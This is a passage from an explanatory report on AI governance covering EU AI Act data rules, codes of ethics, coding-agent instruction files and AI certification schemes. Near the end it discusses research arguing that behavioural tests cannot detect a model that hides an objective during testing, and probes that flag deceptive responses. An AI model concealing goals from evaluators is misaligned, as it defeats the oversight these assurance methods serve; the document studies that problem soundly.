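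Redress is the least developed of the six duties. Incident reports go to the authorities, and the code's reporting rules do not entitle victims to anything. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. A complaint may start an inquiry, but the AI Act gives individuals no explicit right to sue. People who want compensation have to use other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, under which they can claim for damage caused by unlawful use of their personal data.

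### What three sets of data rules ask for

Safe handling of data also depends on six things an outsider can check: lawful origin, quality and representativeness, bias, security, retention and disclosure. Article 10 of the AI Act, the certifiable standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the GDPR divide them differently.

| | AI Act, Article 10 | ISO/IEC 42001, data controls | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful origin | Account for how and where the provider got the data and, for personal data, the original purpose | Document how the organisation acquires and selects data, and record its provenance | Have a legal basis, such as consent, and respect the original purpose |
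| Quality and representativeness | Relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Set quality requirements and meet them | Accurate and, where necessary, up to date |
| Bias | Look for biases that could harm health, safety or rights, and reduce them | No fixed test; the organisation's own quality requirements may cover it | A general principle of fairness |
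| Security | Safeguards for sensitive data; Article 15 covers the system's cybersecurity | Not a data control; ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security | Protection appropriate to the risk |
| Retention | Deletion of sensitive data after bias checks | No set period | No longer than the purpose requires |
| Disclosure | None to the public; other articles require information for authorities and deployers | Internal records that a certifier can inspect | Tell people how and why the organisation uses their data |

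Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply, and it will bind only providers of high-risk systems. Organisations adopt ISO/IEC 42001 voluntarily and can leave out a control if they justify the omission. The GDPR has applied since 2018 to personal data in systems of every risk class, but it does not cover non-personal data, such as data about machine parts.

Suppose that 15 per cent of the people who apply through the ranking tool are over 55, but only 200 of the 10,000 past applications in its training data, or 2 per cent, came from people of that age. The data could still satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule if every record were correct. They could also satisfy the ISO control if the company's own quality requirements did not mention age. Of the three, only Article 10 directly requires the data to represent the people the tool will rank, and the provider would struggle to show that they do.

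Even Article 10 does not define "sufficiently", so the threshold remains open. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that representative data are not sufficient for an unbiased model, nor are they necessary, because developers can give extra weight to under-represented groups during training. The provider in the example might correct the imbalance this way, and could check the result by testing the finished tool on older applicants.

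The GDPR favours deleting personal data, but accountability requires developers to keep evidence. Signatories of the code must keep descriptions of their models, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. A company can usually do both by keeping its test results and deleting the personal data used in the tests, although an auditor could then no longer repeat them.

Developers can use existing formats for much of this documentation. A datasheet records a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and labelling methods, and suitable and unsuitable uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require a datasheet before adding any training dataset to their registries. *TechOps* (2025) provides open templates for documenting data, models and applications under the AI Act. *Dataset Assessment Tools for the AI Act Compliance of High-Risk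 AI Systems* (Gallese and Falletti, 2025) presents FAnFAIR, a tool that helps developers check datasets for bias and poor quality.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

A developer often needs sensitive data to find out whether a system discriminates. Suppose the ranking tool shortlists 285 of 1,000 applicants. An ethnic majority makes up 900 of the applicants and 270 of those shortlisted, a success rate of 30 per cent. Of the other 100 applicants, 15 are shortlisted, a rate of 15 per cent. An employer that does not know the applicants' ethnicity sees only the overall rate of 28.5 per cent and cannot tell that one group does half as well as the other.

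The GDPR prohibits the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the AI Act permitted the use of such data to detect and correct bias, but only by providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to AI models and systems more broadly, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Developers of general-purpose models, or of software outside the high-risk lists, can now use sensitive data for this purpose too.

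The conditions remain strict. The developer must show that it strictly needs the data, and must first consider whether synthetic or non-sensitive data would do. It must also replace names with codes, control access, limit sharing and delete the data promptly. These conditions address the worry that bias testing will become an excuse to collect data on people's religion or health. But they depend on the developer's own judgement of what is necessary, and more companies will now make that judgement.

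The change permits bias checks but does not require them. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias under Article 10, while developers of other systems can now choose to look for it with better data.

### What developers publish about their data

Published documentation falls far short of these demands. In *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain*, Kapitsaki (2026) examined 11,682 datasets on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Each had a dataset card, a page of documentation written by its publisher. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) report that only 3.47 per cent of the cards (about 405) describe the source data and 6.81 per cent (about 796) include a section on bias and limitations.

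Documentation is probably worse across the platform as a whole, because Kapitsaki included only datasets with a card and at least 500 downloads, and popular datasets tend to be better documented. A missing section does not prove that nobody checked for bias, since the publisher may have described the check elsewhere. A sparse card is also not necessarily a breach of Article 10, which binds providers of high-risk systems, not everyone who shares a dataset. But a provider that trains a hiring tool on such data would have to reconstruct where it came from, and may not be able to.

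Model documentation has similar gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers the bills of materials, or structured lists of components and properties, for about 98,000 Hugging Face models. About 39 per cent of these lists name the model's datasets, 17 per cent state technical limitations and 10 per cent contain a safety risk assessment. None has an entry for intended use, which suggests that the lists omit some information that developers publish in ordinary prose.

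Developers who mention the AI Act on the platform do not fill these gaps either. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that these developers' compliance statements mostly concern who is responsible, sometimes passing responsibility to users, and seldom explain how anyone complies.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the AI Office. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the template down into 242 checks. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1, weighted by importance, and a second person verifies the result. The checks produce a transparency score, based on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, based on whether readers can find and understand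 it.

A search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. It found four from other developers, along with a Microsoft document that resembled the template but was not presented as the required summary.

| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
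| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Small developers with far fewer resources than the six companies had managed to complete the template. But the search took place before the AI Office could fine anyone, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Google and OpenAI had said they were still working out the requirements. A high score also does not mean that a developer used data well. The scores are based on the document, without an inspection of the training data, and the template requires relatively little information about licensed data, the only kind Bria's model uses.

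### Whether disclosure produces accountability

Shen and colleagues argue that even if every provider published a complete summary, that alone would change little, because disclosure policies can fail in three separate places.

Policies often require developers to disclose information that does not serve the policy's stated goal. A novelist cannot learn whether a company trained on her book from a statement that the data include copyrighted works. She needs a way to submit a text and find out whether it was in the training data. The researchers call this membership access and know of no policy that mandates it. An auditor checking whether the data are representative needs a large random sample of the data, or all of it.

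Enforcement may also be too weak to secure honest answers. The researchers compare AI disclosure with American food labels, which are often cited as a model for it. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 per cent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but it later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Training data are harder to check than vitamin content, because a model can contain a text without reproducing it. A developer may also lose more by telling the truth than by staying silent. California's law on training data, AB 2013, names no enforcement agency. Violations can bring civil penalties of up to $2,500 each, while admitting to the use of copyrighted books can invite a far more expensive lawsuit.

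Even accurate information may not change what developers do. Few consumers will read a long list of data sources, and those who object may have no alternative if every capable model uses similar data. Companies can respond by relabelling their data instead of improving it.

The best reply is that summaries are mainly for journalists, researchers, competitors and regulators, who can read them on consumers' behalf and investigate vague or implausible answers. Shen and colleagues accept much of this. They call disclosure a necessary first step for protecting personal information and recommend standard formats that such intermediaries can use. In a small example of how this might work, Blankvoort and colleagues sent their findings to the four developers with labelled summaries. The Apertus team, the only one to reply by the time they wrote, confirmed the problems and said it would take them into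 account in its next summary. But this developer already had the highest score, and its promise to improve a summary doesn't show that disclosure can change what a reluctant company trains on.

The reply is stronger in the EU than in California, because the EU's AI Office can demand the documents behind a summary and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. These powers let a regulator check a provider's account, but they do not let the novelist search the training data for her book.

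## Do codes of ethics change what developers do?

Studies have found little sign that merely reading or signing a code of ethics changes developers' choices. The better evidence that codes affect behaviour comes from organisations outside AI that enforce them.

Companies, governments, universities, charities and professional associations all write codes of ethics for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of them for *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. About two in five came from the United States or the United Kingdom, and none came from an individual African or South American country. Some codes cover only the issuer's own staff or members, while others address everyone involved with AI.

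### What 84 codes agreed on

The researchers sorted the contents of the 84 documents into 11 principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

The codes agree less than these counts suggest, because each principle covers several related ideas. Under justice and fairness, one code might call for unbiased data, another for a right to appeal and a third for a fair share of AI's benefits. Few codes defined responsibility, and different codes assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Issuers' interests may also have shaped what the codes said. To make AI more transparent, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

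The codes also left open which principle should take priority when two conflict. For example, checking the ranking tool for age bias requires more data about older applicants, but the privacy principle would give those applicants more control over their data. A developer could put either principle first and cite a code in support. Jobin and colleagues found it equally unclear who should enforce the principles and how an organisation could comply with them.

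### Russia's AI Code of Ethics

Russia's AI code of ethics combines a risk-based approach with clauses on responsibility, data security and voluntary certification. The AI Alliance, an association of technology companies, wrote it with the government's Analytical Center and the Economic Development Ministry, according to RUSSOFT's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics*. The first signatories, in October 2021, included large technology companies and universities such as HSE University, whose experts had helped draft it.

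Under the original text, published in English as *Code of Ethics* (2021), developers should pay attention to ethics in proportion to the risk their systems pose. The table below follows another English edition, *AI Ethics Code*, which refers to "national legislation" without naming a country, apparently so that organisations outside Russia can use the code.

| Clause | What signatories should do | What the clause leaves open |
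|---|---|---|
| Risk-based approach | Take more care where the risk is greater, considering the probability and scale of both known and possible threats | Risk classes, and the point at which a system is too dangerous to use |
| Responsibility | Ensure that a person or legal entity always answers for what a system causes | Who answers in a given case, such as the developer or the operator |
| Data security | Obey data protection law, prevent unauthorised access, and use representative data from lawful and reliable sources | What counts as representative |
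| Voluntary certification | Set up certification schemes if they wish | Who certifies, and with what tests |

A developer could infer from the risk-based clause that the ranking tool deserves more care than a spam filter, but not how much more. Under the discrimination clause, which is more specific but narrower, signatories should verify that their data and algorithms involve no "intentional discrimination". A tool that shortlists one ethnic group at half the rate of another could pass that check if nobody intended the difference, although the code also encourages methods that detect discrimination more broadly. For critical applications, the code encourages an outside risk assessment if this protects the developer's trade secrets and does not impair the system.

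To join, an organisation fills in a form and sends a signed application to the AI Alliance. A commission considers the application and keeps a public register of signatories. Each new signatory should appoint an ethics officer within two months. Joining and following the code may improve an organisation's chances of receiving support measures, so some may sign for reasons other than ethics.

The website *AI Ethics Code* describes the code as nonbinding. A managing director of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, chairs the commission. Its other members include academics, lawyers, and staff of the technology company Yandex and the telecoms company MTS. One of its working groups develops criteria for compliance and assesses signatories against them, so the signatories largely oversee one another. Anyone can report an unethical use of AI to the commission, but the code sets no penalty for a breach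 and no procedure for removing a signatory from the register.

The website reports 1,294 signatories. About a third of them, 423 organisations, joined at a single technology congress, after the total had passed 400. Mass signings like this show that joining is easy. The total does not measure how many signatories appointed an ethics officer or changed a product.

Russia adopted a binding AI law almost five years after the code. The lower house of parliament passed it on 8 July 2026, according to the State Duma's *Law on the Development of AI Technologies in Russia Adopted* (2026). The framework law sets definitions, principles and the powers of state bodies, but the government must still write the detailed rules. Rules on who is responsible for harm caused by AI will also come later, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *State Duma Adopts Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

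Russia's law covers large models with at least a billion parameters. *Russian State Duma Passes AI Regulation Bill* (2026), a report by the state news agency Sputnik, describes two categories. A "sovereign" model is one that a Russian company develops, fully controls and runs in Russian data centres. A "national" model also has a Russian developer but may include foreign open-source components. These categories depend on a model's origin, not its risk. A risk-based bill was under discussion in Russia in 2025, according to Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025).

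### An experiment with the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this claim in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked them to imagine they had just become lead developer at a fictional company.

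The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told one group (29 students and 49 professionals) that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the control group (34 students and 56 professionals) only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 scenarios. Most of these came from dilemmas that developers had described on an online forum, and the researchers favoured scenarios that had divided people in a pilot study. In one of them, modelled on a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber, a developer could take company data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at work. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics (10 per cent) chose to take the data home, as did six of the 56 who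 did not see it (11 per cent). The researchers found no statistically significant difference between those who saw the code and those who did not in any scenario, for students or professionals.

The randomly chosen control group indicates what participants would have chosen without the code, which comparisons between companies can't do, but the groups were small. When a scenario divides people evenly, the difference between the two groups of professionals has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. If the code had moved 10 in every 100 developers to a better choice, the study would probably have missed it. The researchers also tested each scenario separately, so they could have missed a small shift in the same direction across all 11.

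The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether the ACM code adds anything to that general message. It could not show what happens when nobody mentions ethics. It measured what people said they would do after one reading, without a deadline, a manager or a penalty. A code that a company discusses for years and uses in promotion decisions might work differently.

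Another result suggests that concrete cases may influence people more than principles do. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who recognised the story was willing to write such software, while some of the other students were. However, the researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

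Research on codes in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. A meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) cited in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) helps explain the difference. It found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes had an effect only where organisations had built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

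### What developers do at work

Structured methods may do more than a list of principles. In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) gave developers RESOLVEDD, a decision procedure from business ethics. The developers showed more responsibility, although they had no motivation of their own to use the procedure. This suggests that an organisation can change how developers handle ethical questions by requiring a procedure, even if they have no enthusiasm for it.

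In a survey reported in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), around 30 per cent of practitioners said they never worked on AI projects with experts in fields such as ethics or law, and nearly 4 per cent said they always did. Most rated their employer's ethics training as neutral or fairly good, but more rated it ineffective than extremely effective.

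Newer evidence comes from the instructions that developers write for AI coding agents, which write and change software with varying degrees of supervision. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 instruction and settings files from 8,893 public software projects. They used two language models to find statements that matched any of Australia's eight voluntary AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand. Such statements appeared in 39.4 per cent of the files.

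| Principle | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% |
| Fairness | 5.6% |
| Contestability (people can challenge a result) | 1.2% |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 0.6% |

In these files, the principles have become specific enough to follow. Accountability usually means the agent must get a person's approval before making changes, especially irreversible ones. Transparency means the agent must explain its work and admit failures. One file, for example, forbids the agent to call untested output "working".

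The principles have also become narrower. Public codes mostly aim to protect users and society, while these instructions mainly concern developers and the people who maintain the software. The researchers closely read 93 files on fairness and found rules about translation and access for people with disabilities, but none about discrimination or bias. Some files require the agent to leave no trace that AI helped write the code, which is the opposite of what most ethics codes mean by transparency.

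The study does not show that a code of ethics caused any of this. A developer who tells an agent not to delete files without permission may just want to keep the files, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that many of the instructions could be ordinary good engineering. They also did not test whether the agents followed the instructions.

### Why medical ethics has more force

Many AI codes resemble medical ethics in their principles of respecting autonomy, preventing harm and acting fairly. Mittelstadt argues that these principles work in medicine because of institutions that AI development lacks.

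Doctors share a basic aim, the health of the patient, and have a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. The company that makes the ranking tool owes its main duties to its shareholders, and its customer is the employer, not the applicants. The employer may want to shorten a pile of applications as fast as possible, while an applicant wants a careful reading. These interests compete, and no professional duty requires the tool's makers to put the applicant first.

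Medicine has also had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules on research followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. The American Medical Association's code, first published in 1847, now gives highly detailed guidance on particular practices, while the codes of computing associations remain short and theoretical.

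Doctors also have tested ways to turn principles into decisions. Ethics committees consider difficult cases, and hospitals turn the results into policies that staff can follow. AI developers mostly have to decide for themselves what "fair" means, and may not see the effects of their choice. Ethical review also takes time and money, which a company may be unwilling to spend if the review delays a product.

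The last difference is enforcement. A doctor who breaks the profession's rules can lose the licence to practise, and an injured patient can sue. The ACM can expel a member, but that person can keep working as a developer in most countries because no licence is needed. This is the best-supported part of the argument because of the meta-analysis.

Hospitals and drug companies face commercial pressure too, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation keeps it from overriding patients' welfare, and that AI had no comparable framework. He wrote in 2019, before the AI Act attached fines to some of the duties that codes had only recommended. He allowed that the approach based on principles could count as a success if ethics initiatives led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users. The AI Act only partly meets this condition. It creates duties that protect applicants, but it neither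 requires developers to put applicants' interests first nor licenses developers.

### Ethics washing, and the path from code to law

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for codes that improve a company's image without changing its conduct. They also accuse companies of using codes to delay regulation. Mittelstadt finds this charge hard to dismiss, because a vague promise requires nothing of a company but gives policymakers a reason not to legislate.

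*The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (2022) describes Russia's approach as "regulatory gifting", a term for regulation that favours the industry it is supposed to control. Russian officials have openly preferred voluntary rules. When the Bank of Russia issued its own AI code for financial companies, the acting head of its financial technology department called "soft regulation" the most appropriate option for now.

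The gap of almost five years between Russia's code and its law does not prove that the code delayed the law. The government wanted Russian AI companies to grow, so it might have waited just as long without a code. Proving that a code delayed legislation would require evidence that legislators dropped or postponed a specific bill because companies had signed the code.

Defenders answer that legislators later write the codes' ideas and vocabulary into law. A good test of this claim is the rule that people should know when they are dealing with AI. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, one of the 84 documents in the study by Jobin and colleagues. The guidelines included a right to be told when one is interacting with an AI system. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, and the final Act's recitals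 refer to the guidelines. Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

The defence therefore holds for this principle, and the short interval counts against the view that codes always delay legislation. But legislators had to specify who must act, add an exception and set a fine, none of which the guidelines did. They may also not have needed the guidelines for the idea, since California passed a law in 2018 that requires disclosure when bots try to sell something or influence a vote.

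Russia's code contains a weaker version of the same principle, encouraging signatories to inform users when AI affects their human rights or critical areas of their lives. The commission advises on the code's website that disclosure is desirable but should not be required in every case, partly because the use of AI is sometimes obvious. Article 50 has a similar exception, but it applies to a binding requirement rather than a recommendation.

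The code also lists the preservation of "moral, spiritual and cultural values" among the core values for developers, and this principle has a closer counterpart in Russian law. According to Sputnik, the 2026 law requires sovereign and national models to pass a check that they conform to Russian law and to traditional spiritual and moral values. The code may not be the source of this requirement, since Russia's national security strategy had made protecting such values a state priority in July 2021, three months before the first companies signed the code.

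## How does AI certification work, and what does a certificate prove?

Most codes of ethics leave developers to judge their own conduct. Certification adds an outside body that examines a developer and can refuse or withdraw a certificate. What the certificate proves depends on what that body examined. Under ISO/IEC 42001, auditors examine how an organisation manages AI. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, such a certificate is evidence of an audited process but does not prove that any of the organisation's systems is safe, lawful or fair.

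### From a standard to a certificate

A joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023. The standard covers leadership, planning, risk assessment, internal audits and the correction of mistakes. An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). An organisation uses a "statement of applicability" to record which controls it has adopted and which it has left out.

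A certification scheme then sets out what auditors must check against the standard, how long the audit takes and who may carry it out. For ISO/IEC 42001, most of these rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which adds requirements for AI. Certifiers issued some well-known certificates, including Anthropic's in January 2025, before ISO/IEC 42006 came out that July.

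Next, the certifier can seek accreditation, and the accreditation body can use ISO/IEC 42006 as its criteria. For example, the Standards Council of Canada accredited MHM Advisory as the country's first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, according to Sartoretto (2025) in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand the client's type of AI and its industry. These requirements are modest for someone who has to question the developers of an advanced model. Until the end of 2027, lead auditors may count information security audits in place of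 the required AI audits.

Suppose Larkfield, an invented company with 60 employees, makes the tool that ranks job applicants and wants a certificate. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether Larkfield will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier needs that material, the audit cannot go ahead until Larkfield grants access.

The audit has two stages. The auditors first read Larkfield's documents, including its AI policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability, to see whether the company is ready. They then check whether staff do what the documents describe. They might pick one release of the tool, ask for the records of its tests and interview the manager who approved it. If they find a serious failure to meet the standard, Larkfield must correct it before the certifier issues a certificate.

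The certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. It covers a defined scope, which can be narrow. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, received a certificate in November 2024 that covered four named services, so a customer using a different Amazon AI service could not rely on it. The first surveillance audit a year later produced no findings, according to AWS. Between audits, a certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate, or reduce its scope.

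### How a certified company's product can fail

Larkfield's policy requires a bias test before every release. A named manager must then decide whether the result is acceptable and record the reasons. In the latest test, the tool shortlisted 30 per cent of applicants from the ethnic majority and 15 per cent of those from a minority. The manager wrote that differences in work experience explained the gap, approved the release and set a review for six months later. The auditors find a suitable policy, a completed test and a recorded decision, so Larkfield gets its certificate.

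Larkfield then submits the tool to a product certification scheme. Among other things, the scheme requires each group's shortlisting rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines.

ratio of shortlisting rates = 15% ÷ 30% = 0.5

The tool needed 0.8, so it fails. The two results are consistent because the auditors assessed a procedure and the product testers assessed an outcome. A demanding auditor might have challenged the manager's explanation, and would have objected if Larkfield had broken a limit in its own policy. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum ratio. Conversely, a start-up with a fair tool but no written procedures could pass the product test and fail the audit.

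ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, so Larkfield may advertise its certified management system but cannot put a certification mark on the tool. However, a product scheme can reuse the management certificate to avoid repeating checks. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends combining a certificate for the management system with one for the product.

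The gap matters most where a failure can injure someone. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify the safety or security of AI that controls physical machines. The paper proposes keeping the auditors' verdict and adding a separate diagnosis of the machine's protections. The researchers tried this on the records of an accident involving a Cruise robotaxi.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not establish compliance with the AI Act, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of compliance. Where the Act requires an outside assessment, that assessment is a separate procedure. BSI obtained temporary accreditation in March 2026 to carry it out for biometric systems (BSI, 2026).

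### What other schemes examine

The British Standards Institution (BSI) certifies management systems and tests products. In October 2026 it launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The language-model service is for companies that have adapted a model to their own use. Testers assess the model's outputs against measurable criteria in realistic situations, but BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* names no pass mark, so a buyer cannot tell how good a model has to be to pass.

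Some companies hold both kinds of certificate. Corsight, which makes facial recognition software, has one for its management system under ISO/IEC 42001 and a separate BSI mark for its AI. For the mark, BSI tested the software on controlled datasets and degraded data, checked for bias, and reviewed how Corsight manages the product over its lifetime, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*.

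Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework with free software, and a company can use it without an outside certifier. The company runs technical tests on its own system and answers questions about its procedures. The resulting report provides evidence about both, but it gives no overall pass or fail and is not a certificate.

The engineering association IEEE runs CertifAIEd, a certification program in which trained assessors examine a system's transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, certifies AI agents. Outside auditors review the applicant's controls, testers try to make the agent fail, and insurers use the results in deciding whether to cover losses the agent may cause.

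| Scheme | What it examines | Who examines it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | A certification body | Certificate, typically for three years |
| BSI language-model assessment | Outputs of a model that a company has adapted | BSI | Independent test results |
| BSI mark held by Corsight | Performance, bias, resilience and management of facial recognition | BSI | Product mark |
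| AI Verify | A system's test results and the procedures behind it | Usually the company itself | Report without a pass or fail |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A system's transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | Trained assessors | Certificate and mark |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's behaviour and the controls around it | Outside auditors and testers | Certificate that can support insurance |

Insurers have a reason to want strict tests, because they pay when a certified agent causes an insured loss, while most certifiers lose only some reputation. But this incentive applies only to harm that leads to a claim, and an applicant who never learns that software rejected her unfairly will not file one.

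### How many organisations hold a certificate

ISO keeps no official count of certificates under ISO/IEC 42001. NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) repeats an industry estimate of roughly 350 certified organisations worldwide by mid-2026. That figure is small, even though NovelVista sells training in the standard and has an interest in presenting it as popular. BSI (2026), which sells the certificates, also wrote in April that few organisations had obtained one.

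ISO's survey for 2024 counted 96,709 valid certificates for information security management (ISO/IEC 27001) and 1,474,118 for quality management (ISO 9001), according to GlobalSTD (2025). If the estimate of 350 AI certificates is about right, there are roughly 275 information security certificates for every AI one. But the AI standard is much newer, and accredited certification began only in 2024–2025 (*LAAF*, 2026).

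In a survey quoted by BSI, 26 per cent of respondents said they were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation can say this without an audit, so the figure indicates how many might later apply for certification, but not how many would pass.

### Why AI is difficult to certify

A developer can change an AI system every week, whereas a certified kettle stays the same after it leaves the factory. At the average pace of major model releases cited by Gomez and colleagues, a developer could release about ten models during a three-year certificate. Management-system certification handles this better than product certification because auditors can check that every new version goes through the same procedure. A product certifier has to decide which changes are large enough to require new tests. Requiring too few means the certificate soon no longer matches the product, but small companies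 can't afford certification if it requires too many.

Tests also cover a tiny share of the situations that a system will meet. Suppose testers give Larkfield's tool 300 applications and find no serious errors. A tool that makes serious errors in 1 per cent of cases would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the test is not enough to confidently rule out an error rate just under 1 per cent. If employers use the tool on a million applications a year, that rate would produce almost 10,000 serious errors. The calculation also assumes that the 300 test applications resemble the real ones. A perfect score on applications for office jobs would be weak evidence of how well the tool ranks nurses.

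This kind of test cannot verify some claims, however many cases it includes. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that testers can often establish limits on bias or show that a model has a particular ability by observing its outputs. But they argue that such tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing gives the same answers as a model that has none. Of the seven governance instruments they studied most closely, AI Verify came closest to matching its claims with suitable evidence because it links each principle to a test or a question, but it also fell short on deception and hidden objectives.

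Seth and Sankarapu also want auditors to look inside models. They cite research in which probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and raised false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. Even that accuracy may not be enough for a certificate. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe checking 100,000 responses will catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so around ten alarms in eleven will be false. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that methods for examining the inside of models are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

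Auditors often lack the access they need to use these methods. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release, has no legal power to demand access to them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute lost access for 17 days in September 2026, after the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models until US agencies had reviewed them. A private certifier has less influence than a government and may fear losing the client if it insists on access.

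Even with full access, auditors have to decide what to measure. Suppose 30 per cent of Larkfield's majority applicants and 15 per cent of its minority applicants are qualified for the job, and the tool shortlists exactly the qualified people. It makes no errors in either group, so it passes any test that compares error rates, but it fails the four-fifths rule because it shortlists minority applicants at half the rate of majority applicants. Neither measure is simply wrong. Auditors who compare error rates assume that the employer's idea of "qualified" is fair, while those who apply the four-fifths rule treat a large gap as a reason to question that idea. A buyer therefore learns very little from a certificate marked "tested for bias" if it doesn't name the measure.

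Regulators and standards bodies are still working on such criteria. According to usd's *A5* (2026), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (also called BSI, but unrelated to the British body) published a draft framework for auditing AI in July 2026 and invited comments until the end of August.

### The UK's plan for a better market

The UK market for AI assurance, which includes certification, testing, auditing and related advice, is unusually well documented. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assurance firms were a small part of the market, with only 84 of the 524 companies specialising in AI assurance, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026).

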